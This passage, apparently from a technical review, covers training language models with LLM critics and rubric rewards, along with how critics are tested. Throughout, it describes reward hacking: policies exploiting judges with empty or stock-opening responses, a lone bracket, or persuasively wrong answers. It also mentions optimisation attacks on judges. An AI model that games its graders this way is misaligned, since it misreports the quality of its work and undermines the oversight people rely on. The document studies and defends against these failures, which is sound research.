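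GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also made the judgments behind the win rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose this to keep disagreements between two judges from confusing the comparison, but it means the win rates measure success by GPT-4.1's own standards. The HealthBench results are more independent and mostly follow the same order.

Better criteria delayed over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised with one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly on both win rate and benchmark score. When the rubrics were revised with four diverse pairs, the decline came much later. Even the best rubric in the table matched GPT-4.1's preference on fewer than half of the strong pairs.

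### Setting the weights

*Chasing the Tail* gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. To choose the weight, GPT-4.1 had to consider how frustrated a user would be if the response failed the criterion, and whether that failure would make the response wrong.

A weighted average lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. In the proof example, a trace whose steps don't follow can still earn 0.6 by meeting the other three criteria. Giving the first criterion more weight lowers that score but makes the reward depend more on a single verdict.

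Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this trade-off. If the critic's errors on different criteria are independent, average out to zero and have the same variance τ², the variance of the error in the reward is τ²/M, where

M = (Σ wₖ)² / Σ wₖ²

M is the effective number of criteria. Four equal weights give an M of 4, and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 3.3. Raising the first weight from 4 to 14 cuts M to 1.9, so the reward is about as noisy as if the rubric had two equally weighted criteria. Averaging reduces noise this much only if the critic's errors on different criteria are independent. A critic swayed by a confident tone may overrate a trace on every criterion at once, and adding criteria won't correct that.

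Weights can also be negative, to penalise a fault. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves negative weights out of the denominator. If the proof rubric also had a criterion worth −2 for claiming a result without proving it, a trace that met every positive criterion but had this fault would earn 8/10. A trace that loses more points than it earns gets a negative reward.

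A critic can misread a penalty criterion by judging whether the answer is good instead of whether the fault is present. For the criterion "fails to give accurate information", the right verdict on an accurate answer is "false", and a critic that says "true" because the answer is good will penalise the wrong traces. Zhang, Li and colleagues include worked examples in the critic's prompt to prevent this. *Chasing the Tail* avoids the problem by wording every criterion so that "yes" is always the favourable verdict.

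### Information for the critic only

The critic can be given material that the policy doesn't have. This usually includes the rubric, and it can also include a reference solution, a patient's chart or the document the question came from. Grading is then easier, because the critic can look up facts instead of relying on memory.

Bhattarai and colleagues built their system around this idea. They took roughly 100,000 documents from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight OpenAI model, wrote questions about each document and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria for each question, so no person had to write or annotate the criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. The critic was GPT-OSS-20B, which is smaller than the model that wrote the rubrics. It received the question, the response, the rubric and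 the relevant passage.

Each training step used 64 questions with 32 responses each, so the critic had 2,048 responses to grade. Because the rubrics are written only once but grading happens at every step, the team used a large model to write the rubrics and a cheaper one to grade.

On questions kept out of training, the original model earned 26.1% of the available reward. A version trained to imitate sample answers from the same documents earned 41.8%, and the policy trained on the critic's rewards earned 71.7%. But the same critic graded this test, so learning to exploit the critic would also have raised the policy's score. The team had no independent check of the critic's accuracy.

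Four outside benchmarks with known answers offer some reassurance:

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder subset of GPQA Main) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

The policy improved on all of them, so the training probably did more than teach it to score well with one critic. The evidence is still limited, since it comes from one training run. The original model also scored at about the level of guessing on GPQA, where questions have four options, and some of the improvement could come from giving answers in the expected format more reliably.

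The experiment doesn't measure how much the hidden passage helps, because the team didn't train a comparison policy with a critic that lacked it. The passage also can't make up for gaps in the rubric. All the weights are zero or positive, so an invented claim lowers the reward only if it affects a criterion's score. The rubrics also list expected keywords, and a policy might learn to match some by scattering likely technical terms through its answers.

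### Asking for the verdict

Once the critic has its material, the developers have to decide what it should write. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested several options in September 2026. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions. The critics were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on four test sets.

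They started with a separate critic call for each criterion, in which the critic wrote a critique and then a yes/no verdict. They then changed one feature at a time. There are eight comparisons per critic because two policies were evaluated on four test sets, with training on only one domain for each test set. The table shows how often each change raised the trained policy's average score.

| Change | Qwen2.5-3B critic | GPT-OSS-20B critic |
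|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 10 instead of yes/no | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Verdict before the critique | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8, with 2 ties |
| All criteria in one call | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so these counts suggest tendencies and little more.

**Graded scores allow partial credit and produce fewer ties than yes/no verdicts.** With yes/no verdicts, the proof rubric allows only 11 different rewards, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so two traces with different strengths can easily get the same reward. Scores from 0 to 10 allow many more possible rewards. Graded scores reduced the share of response pairs with equal rewards in all eight combinations of policy, critic and domain.

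Their effect on accuracy depended on the critic. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose in three of the four combinations of policy and domain. With GPT-OSS-20B, it fell in all four, even though the trained policies usually improved. Accuracy meant agreement with the majority of three stronger models for yes/no verdicts, and closeness to those models' average for graded scores, so the two accuracy figures aren't fully comparable.

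**Critique first or last.** An LLM writes from left to right, so a critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Still, the smaller critic trained better policies when it gave its verdict first. On one of the science tests, this order raised the average score from 0.302 to 0.346, well beyond the variation between runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak critic may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict that matches it. For the stronger critic, the order made little consistent difference. When the verdict comes first, the critique is an after-the-fact explanation and may not reveal why the critic chose that score.

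**One call or several.** Grading all of a response's criteria in one call saves compute. With 2,048 responses per step and 5 to 10 criteria each, separate calls would mean 10,000 to 20,000 calls per step. *Chasing the Tail* and Bhattarai and colleagues both use a single call per response. With Qwen2.5-3B as the critic, grading the criteria together made verdicts more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. On science questions, it also raised the share of tied pairs from 33% to 57% for one policy and from 26% to 64% for the other. GPT-OSS-20B was much less sensitive to the change, so a single call looks more reasonable with a capable critic.

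The critic can also give a single overall score instead of separate verdicts. This suits qualities that are hard to break into parts, but the critic then determines how much each criterion matters, and a developer can't see which one caused a low score.

The score a critic writes is sampled, so the same critique can lead to different scores. The reward can instead be the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the critic gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the average is 7.1. For a yes/no verdict, the equivalent is the probability of "yes". Using these probabilities removes the randomness of sampling the final score and makes exact ties rare, but it requires access to the critic's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

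It also works less well after a critique. Once the critic has written that the third step is invalid, it will probably put nearly all its probability on a low score, even if it could easily have written a favourable critique. To capture that uncertainty, a team has to sample several critiques and average their scores. The studies above all train on the critic's written scores, so they provide no evidence about which approach trains a better policy.

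### How much ties matter

Zhang, Li and colleagues measure ties in two ways. The first is the share of response pairs within a group that have equal rewards. If six of eight responses earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 54%. The policy can still learn from this group because the rewards aren't all the same. The second is the share of groups in which every response earns the same reward, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

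The researchers' results suggest that the tie rate is only weakly related to how well the trained policy scores, although fewer ties should help and the researchers use this to explain the advantage of graded scores. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's answers to medical questions, 35% of pairs were tied if it wrote critiques before its verdicts and 69% if it gave verdicts alone. The share of groups with no differences in score was 6% with critiques and 39% without. The trained policies scored almost the same: 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench, and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other medical test. The tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run, so they may not describe the whole of training.

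Breaking ties between traces helps only if the critic usually scores the better trace higher. Random scores would also break ties, and GRPO would magnify their meaningless differences just as it magnifies real ones.

### Verdicts that the program can't read

Most of these systems have the critic return its scores in JSON, a text format that a program can parse. Sometimes the critic breaks the format, omits a criterion or awards more points than the maximum. Bhattarai and colleagues limit each reward to between 0 and 1 and give a response zero reward if the program can't parse the critic's output.

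Giving zero reward when the critic's verdict is unreadable prevents the policy from gaining reward by confusing the critic, but it can punish good work. If the verdict on trace A in the proof example were unreadable, A's reward would drop from 1.0 to 0 and its advantage from +1.27 to −1.53. Training would discourage A, the best of the four proofs, more than any other, while C's advantage would rise to +0.72.

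Leaving A out of the group would preserve the order of the other three, but a policy could then escape a low score by writing bad traces that reliably make the critic's output impossible to parse. When failures are random, it is safer to ask the critic again and give a zero if it keeps failing. The program should record these zeros separately from the ones the critic awards. In Bhattarai and colleagues' run, the number of zero-reward outcomes fell steadily, which could mean the answers improved or the critic's verdicts became easier to parse.

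## Why a fixed critic's scores become less accurate as the policy changes

If the critic is fixed, misalignment can grow only because what the policy writes changes. Training can make the texts the critic misjudges more or less common, and a simple mathematical model shows when each happens.

### Splitting the score into quality and error

Write the critic reward for an output y as

r(y) = q(y) + e(y)

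where q is true quality and e is the critic's error, which is positive when the critic is too generous. The average of e over the policy's current outputs is the gap that defines reward misalignment.

Suppose that training tilts the starting policy π₀ towards high scores with strength η:

π_η(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(η·r(y))

At η = 0, the tilted policy is the starting policy. As η grows, high-scoring outputs take up more of the total probability. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes this tilting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The tilt's strength, η, corresponds to 1/β in *Chasing the Tail*, so a weaker penalty allows a stronger tilt. If engineers replace the reference model with the latest policy and continue training, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, two tilts of strength η amount to one of strength 2η.

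Take any property f of an output, such as its length or its quality. Its average under the tilted policy is

E[f] = Σ π₀(y) f(y) e^(η·r(y)) / Σ π₀(y) e^(η·r(y))

Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

dE[f]/dη = E[f·r] − E[f]·E[r] = Cov(f, r)

A property therefore becomes more common if, among the policy's current outputs, it goes with high scores. Putting q and then e in place of f, and using r = q + e, gives

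- rate of change of average quality = Var(q) + Cov(q, e)
- rate of change of average error = Var(e) + Cov(q, e)

Var(q) measures how much the current outputs differ in quality. If they differ a lot, training can favor the better ones. This term can only raise quality.

Var(e) measures how uneven the critic's errors are. If a critic overrates every output by 0.1, Var(e) is zero and the error does no harm here, just as adding a constant bonus to every reward doesn't change GRPO's advantages. Uneven errors widen the gap because training selects the outputs that the critic overrates most.

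If the critic tends to overrate the better outputs, Cov(q, e) is positive, and average quality and average error both rise faster. If it tends to overrate the worse outputs, Cov(q, e) is negative and quality improves more slowly. When Cov(q, e) is below −Var(q), average quality falls.

The two rates add up to Var(r), which is never negative. The average critic reward therefore rises whether quality is rising or falling.

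The gap doesn't have to widen. If a critic pulls every score halfway towards 0.5, its error is −(q − 0.5)/2, so Var(e) = Var(q)/4 and Cov(q, e) = −Var(q)/2. Quality then rises half as fast as it would with a perfect critic, while the average error falls because the critic increasingly underrates the improving outputs.

These variances and covariances are taken over the outputs the current policy writes for a given prompt, so they change as the policy changes, even though e(y) stays the same for every y. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al.) calculates what happens under the same kind of tilt when a critic ranks the best responses in reverse order. The results can look acceptable while the policy is close to its starting point and get much worse as it moves away.

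### What happens when the outputs become alike

Suppose that early in training, the quality of the responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.2, the critic's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then Var(q) is 0.04 and Var(e) is 0.01, so 80% of the rise in critic reward comes from better quality. Later, nearly all the responses are good, and the standard deviation of quality has dropped to 0.05. If the standard deviation of the error is still 0.1, only 20% of the rise comes from better quality, because the responses now differ less in quality.

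Group normalisation then enlarges the remaining differences between scores, because it divides them by their standard deviation, which has fallen from about 0.22 to 0.11. An error of 0.1 in one trace's favour used to add about 0.45 to its advantage and now adds about 0.89.

The critic's errors may also shrink as the outputs become more alike, but the calculation still holds if they shrink more slowly than the differences in quality. That seems likely if the critic responds to wording or layout. Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when the scores within a group are nearly identical. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models often give such scores, especially late in training, when the responses are more homogeneous.

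*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, describes Dr. GRPO, one of the GRPO variants that leave out the division. Updates then shrink along with the differences in score, so a small scoring error has only a small effect on them. But in the example above, 80% of the remaining signal would still be error.

The same problem arises when the outputs are uniformly bad. If quality q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy is right with probability p, then Var(q) = p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the policy solves half its attempts and about 0.05 when it solves either 95% or 5% of them. On a problem the policy never solves, every difference between scores is critic error. If the critic wrongly accepts one of eight traces and rejects the rest, that trace gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with only +0.38 for each accepted trace when the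 critic accepts seven of eight.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against several LLM judges and found that it learned to exploit them only on hard prompts. An accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones. Easy prompts offer some protection because the group already contains many correct answers that the judge accepts.

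### A stylised example with three types of output

In this invented example, 60% of a policy's outputs are correct, 35% are plainly wrong and 5% are persuasively wrong. A fixed critic accepts 90% of the correct outputs, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 98% of the persuasively wrong ones.

Each round of training multiplies the share of each type by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. In the first round, the three shares become 0.54, 0.035 and 0.049 before rescaling. These add up to 0.624, so correct outputs now make up 0.54/0.624, or 87%. (This is the tilt from above, with the logarithm of the acceptance rate as the score and the number of rounds as η.)

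| Round | Correct (%) | Plainly wrong (%) | Persuasively wrong (%) | Accepted by the critic (%) | Critic's verdicts that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 62 | 86 |
| 1 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 86 | 83 |
| 2 | 90.4 | 0.7 | 8.9 | 90 | 82 |
| 10 | 83.7 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 91 | 76 |
| 20 | 68.6 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 93 | 62 |
| 30 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 51.7 | 94 | 44 |

In the first two rounds, training removes the plainly wrong outputs, which the critic scores low, and accuracy rises by 30 points. After that, nearly all the remaining outputs are either correct or persuasively wrong, and the critic scores the persuasively wrong ones slightly higher. The ratio of persuasively wrong to correct outputs therefore grows by about 9% per round (0.98/0.90 ≈ 1.09), and by round 30 the persuasively wrong outputs outnumber the correct ones.

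The critic judges each type as accurately as before, but the policy now mostly writes the type that the critic judges least accurately. The acceptance rate rises slowly, by four points between rounds 2 and 30, so someone looking only at that curve would probably conclude that training had nearly converged.

Quality starts to fall when Cov(q, e), the covariance between an output's quality and the critic's error, drops below −Var(q). A correct output scores 0.90 when it should score 1, an error of −0.10, and a persuasive wrong one scores 0.98 when it should score 0, an error of +0.98. Once only these two types remain, Cov(q, e) is −1.08 times Var(q), slightly below that threshold.

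Now suppose the critic accepts 88% of the persuasively wrong outputs instead of 98%. Its overall accuracy at the start is only slightly higher, 86.1% instead of 85.6%, but it now accepts correct outputs slightly more often than any kind of wrong output. The policy reaches 92% accuracy after two rounds and 96% after thirty, and the critic's accuracy ends at 87%. If the critic accepts exactly 90% of the persuasively wrong outputs, the same rate as for correct ones, the ratio of correct to persuasively wrong outputs stays at 12 to 1, and the policy's accuracy settles at about 92%.

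A critic can therefore be wrong often without ruining the policy, as long as it doesn't accept any type of wrong output more often than it accepts correct outputs. Its average accuracy at the start of training is very weak evidence of whether it meets that condition.

### How closely this resembles GRPO

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar process from GRPO itself, and compare it to natural selection: types of output that score above the group's average spread, and the others decline. In the simplest version, with one correct and one wrong type, the outcome depends on

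J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

where the true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the critic accepts. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%, and errors only slow it down. If J is negative, accuracy collapses. They tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards, and accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell according to the sign of J.

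Most critics are better than chance, but the result assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same, and Rad and colleagues note that it may drift. In the three-type example, the critic starts by accepting 21% of wrong outputs overall, so J is 0.69. Training removes the wrong outputs that the critic would reject, and J drops to 0.29 after one round and −0.02 after two, when accuracy begins to fall. Random errors that are equally likely for every wrong answer can't cause this reversal, because they give no wrong answer an advantage over another.

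*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that an idealised version of GRPO, with rewards of 0 or 1, settles at a higher success rate than the reference model's, where success means getting a reward of 1. As *Checking the Checkers* points out, the result holds for any 0-or-1 reward, so GRPO also amplifies false positives.

In real runs, the policy can only be rewarded for outputs it samples, so which exploit appears first depends partly on how often the starting policy writes it. Later, how often the judge accepts an exploit seems to matter more. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second exploit took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. This matches the logic of the example, because once one exploit fills most of a group, only outputs with a higher acceptance rate can beat the group's average.

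Some outputs are also easier to learn than others. In the tilted policy, two outputs with the same score gain probability in the same proportion, but a neural network may need thousands of updates to get better at proofs and far fewer to pick up a stock phrase. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies shift towards superficial features because producing them is easier than reasoning better. If so, a critic might need to score correct work clearly higher than the alternatives, since equal scores could favour whatever is easier to write. A particular exploit might also be so hard to learn that the network never reaches it.

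A critic's bad preference does not always lead to the full decline shown in the table. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports runs in which a frozen judge's acceptance rate rose while accuracy on held-out problems barely changed.

### The history: overoptimisation of reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the rise and fall of true quality several years before LLM critics became common. The OpenAI researchers had too many responses to score with human judges, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for the policies' responses.

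The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the small model's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the experiments. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting score at 2.72 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peaks were higher and came later. More preference data also helped. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters didn't overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion: the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

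A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be sensitive to their training settings. It fits the tilting model, in which β sets how far the policy moves along a path determined by the critic's scores.

Later work suggests that the pattern is fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

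In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues re-examined how the amount of preference data affects overoptimisation, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The highest gold score reached before the decline grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Across the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, √(log M) rises by only 40%. On this evidence, more preference data postpones overoptimisation, but each further delay requires far more data than the last. They selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy, so the exact relationship may differ in a real training run.

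These results all come from reward models trained on preferences or from training directly on preferences. An off-the-shelf LLM critic has no M, and there is no reason to expect the fitted constants to carry over. But the derivation above applies to any fixed score, so a rise and fall is also possible with a critic.

### Old errors becoming common, and new ones appearing

The critic's accuracy can fall because training favors outputs that the critic has always scored too highly, like the persuasively wrong ones in the example. It can also fall because training leads the policy to write kinds of text that nobody has tested the critic on.

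Gao and colleagues discuss both. For selection, they consider a reward model whose score is true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the share of an increase in score that reflects real quality is

Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

which is the 80% or 20% calculated earlier. Noise of this kind makes the score too optimistic but never makes quality fall. The tilting model gives the same answer without assuming normal distributions: if error is independent of quality in the starting policy, the tilt keeps it independent, the covariance stays at zero, and quality can't go down.

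Gao and colleagues saw their gold scores fall, so they mainly blame the policy's shift toward outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may learn that longer is always better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

That explanation is plausible, but a falling gold score doesn't prove it. Selection alone can lower the score if the critic's errors favour bad outputs, a possibility Gao and colleagues allow for when they say their noise assumptions may not hold. In the three-type example, accuracy falls from 90% to 48% even though every type of output was present from the start.

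A test on the starting policy's outputs can miss errors that are rare at first but become common during training. If a developer checks the critic on 10,000 of these outputs, about 500 will be persuasively wrong, and careful labelling would reveal the problem. Suppose instead that persuasively wrong outputs are one in a million and the critic always accepts them. The test would have a 99% chance of including none, but under the same reweighting rule they would still overtake the correct outputs after about 130 rounds. They would look entirely new to the developer, although mathematically this is selection, because the type existed at the start.

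A run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million outputs, would probably sample something that rare several times, while a shorter run might never sample it. In Rad and colleagues' model, a type with a starting share of exactly zero can never appear. Language models give almost every text some probability, so in practice whether a type appears depends on how much the policy samples.

Training can also make rare combinations of habits common. Suppose a policy restates the question's key terms in 1% of its outputs, claims to have checked its work in 1%, and cites an unnecessary theorem in 1%. If these habits are independent, all three occur together in one output in a million. If the critic scores outputs slightly higher for each habit, and training raises each to 50%, all three will occur together in one output in eight. Even if the critic scores outputs with any one of these habits accurately,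 it may misjudge outputs that have all three.

Huang and colleagues give a general upper bound on reward misalignment at a given training step, which is a constant plus a term that grows with the shift in the policy's distribution. The bound allows misalignment to grow as the policy changes but doesn't show that it will, because a policy can change a lot and still produce texts that the critic judges accurately.

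### A drift measure that can't detect this problem

Shan and Shao, in their August 2026 survey of rubric-based training, use the term "semantic drift" for a change in what a criterion means during training while its wording stays the same. They list three causes: the policy's outputs change, the policy learns to meet the letter of a criterion without its intent, and the critic itself changes. They propose measuring drift on a fixed set of responses:

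Drift(t) = 1 − corr(sₜ, s₀)

Here s₀ is the criterion's score for each response at the start, sₜ is its score for the same response at step t, and corr is a correlation, such as Spearman's rank correlation. If drift passes a chosen threshold, the developers rewrite the rubric or ask people to review it.

For a fixed, deterministic critic, the drift measure is always zero, unless all the scores are equal, in which case the correlation is undefined. The critic gives the same responses the same scores each time, so sₜ equals s₀ for every response and the correlation is 1. In the three-type example, the measure would be zero both in round 2, when the policy's accuracy is 90%, and in round 30, when it is 48%.

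The measure can therefore detect only the third listed cause, a change in the critic, because the other two don't affect the critic's scores for old responses. As evidence for the first cause, Shan and Shao cite EvoLM, a system in which a vague criterion about mathematical accuracy developed into one stating that the answer is 144. But the text of the rubric changed, so the example doesn't show that a fixed criterion acquired a new meaning.

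A fixed critic that samples its critiques at random would also show some drift, but because of sampling noise. If random noise makes up 20% of the variance in its scores, two sets of scores for the same responses will correlate at about 0.8. Drift, measured as one minus that correlation, will then be about 0.2 from the first re-test onwards, however well or badly the policy is doing.

The measure is more useful when developers retrain the critic or revise its rubric during a run, because it shows whether the new version still ranks old responses in the same order. Shan and Shao say that the measure still needs empirical validation. They also suggest anchoring the scores to a strong, unchanging judge or to human ratings, which could reveal errors that the critic had from the start. But as long as the set of responses is fixed, even perfect human ratings cover only what the policy, or another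 model that wrote the responses, was producing when the set was assembled.

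## Testing the critic before training

### Why benchmark accuracy isn't enough

Developers often choose a critic by its score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of responses whose quality people or other models have already judged. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two critics with nearly equal scores on three benchmarks. RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%, and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each critic under the same settings. The critic reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests.

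One likely reason is that a benchmark doesn't contain the outputs the policy will write. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, where the policy never changes. In reinforcement learning, the results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

Benchmark accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified kind of policy that some mistakes barely affect training. If the critic's wrong score for an output is still below the starting policy's average reward, the update generally makes that output less likely anyway. Mistakes about outputs that the starting policy almost never writes also matter little, but the starting probability below which this is guaranteed shrinks exponentially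 with the length of training. When the policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones, scoring the mediocre ones too low can even help, because it can stop training from settling on them.

Shang and colleagues then built accuracy measures that account for how harmful each mistake is expected to be. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. In experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, asking GPT-OSS-20B for graded scores lowered its measured accuracy but usually improved the trained policies, which also suggests caution about relying on measured accuracy.

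### Sampling the starting policy and labelling its outputs

For a more useful test, the developers first sample responses to the training prompts from the model they are about to train, using the same settings as in the planned run. Lyu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 250 problems, or 4,000 in all, which is about 5% of the responses in one of their training runs. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate is probably below 0.075%.

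It helps to sort the prompts by difficulty first, because difficulty later mattered a great deal. The team gave the policy eight attempts at each problem and called a problem hard if the policy solved it once or twice, and easy if the policy solved it five to seven times.

Each sampled response then needs a gold label. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, though the program is worth checking too. When the team checked theirs by hand on 200 responses, it was right about 195. It had marked the other five wrong because they lacked the required box around the result, although their answers were correct.

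For open-ended work, the labels have to come from people or a stronger judge, and they may be much less reliable. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, had two people label 200 responses as harmful or harmless under the same guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The sample deliberately included many doubtful cases, but a critic most needs testing on those cases.

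### Measuring AUC and the false-positive rate

Once the developers have labels, they can compute the critic's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen wrong one. This is a useful first check, and Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found that the AUC before training predicted how severe the hacking became.

The critic's AUC should be computed separately for each prompt and then averaged. A critic that gives every response to an easy prompt 0.9 and every response to a hard prompt 0.4 would have a fairly good AUC over the pooled responses, because more of the responses to easy prompts are correct. Within each prompt, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance, and its scores would give GRPO no training signal.

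A critic can also have a high AUC but give its highest scores to wrong outputs. Suppose it gives every correct output 0.8, 95% of wrong outputs 0.3 and the other 5% of wrong outputs 0.99. Its AUC is 0.95, but training will favour the wrong outputs that score 0.99. The developers therefore need the false-positive rate for each kind of wrong output as well as the overall rate.

Even testing a critic on the starting policy's own answers can miss flaws that those answers rarely expose. Six of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested had balanced accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99 on the policy's own answers, but policies later exploited most of them.

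### Probing with empty and superficial outputs

The next step is to give the critic responses that contain no work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, saw the need for this test when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens that contained only stock openings such as "Thought process:". The critic, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewarded these responses even though it was given the correct answer.

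The team then tested a range of critics with ten superficial responses to five sets of questions. Some of the responses were punctuation marks or a blank space, and others were stock openings in several languages. Every critic had a reference answer to compare with the response. In the table, VerifyBench is a benchmark for checking responses against reference answers, and the worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set of questions.

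| Critic | VerifyBench accuracy (%) | Superficial responses accepted, average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.70 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.00 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.45 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.30 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.15 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.50 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.05 | 12.6 | 31.0 |

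Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on the benchmark, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses more than four times as often. The team trained its own critic, Master-RM-7B, on ordinary graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong. Its results show that a critic can resist these responses without losing accuracy.

Larger models did not consistently produce fewer false positives. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the one with 0.5 billion parameters produced the fewest, but it was nearly useless as a judge. False positives rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

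The prompt also affected the false positive rate, in ways that would be hard to predict. Having the critic reason first and then taking a majority vote over five attempts cut Qwen2.5-72B's false positives from 51% to 5% on questions from mixed subjects. The same change raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 88% on school mathematics. Leaving the question out of the prompt, with only the response and the reference answer, reduced Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 88% to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62% to 50% on open-domain questions. A probe is therefore informative only if it uses the exact prompt and settings planned for training.

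Some newer critics do much better than these. Lyu and colleagues audited two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted a stock opening on 1.5% of problems, a single verdict word on 0.4%, and none of the other patterns they tried. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was also close to immune, except that it accepted a lone opening bracket on 85% of problems. A developer who tried only a few of the better-known tricks would have missed this flaw.

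A clean result shows only that the critic isn't fooled by the strings in the probe. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes attacks that use optimisation to find text that misleads a judge, and training a policy against a critic is, in effect, also a search for such text. For a critic that grades against a rubric, sensible additions to the probe include a restatement of the question and a bare claim that the response meets every criterion.

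### Predicting which flaw the policy will exploit

Probing may turn up a dozen flaws, most of which the policy will never find. Lyu and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer could tell in advance which one would cause trouble. GRPO can reinforce a flaw only if the policy writes the pattern and the critic rewards it, so they multiplied the two rates to get each pattern's exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

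N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the critic accepts a response with the pattern. Their product is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step at the start of training.

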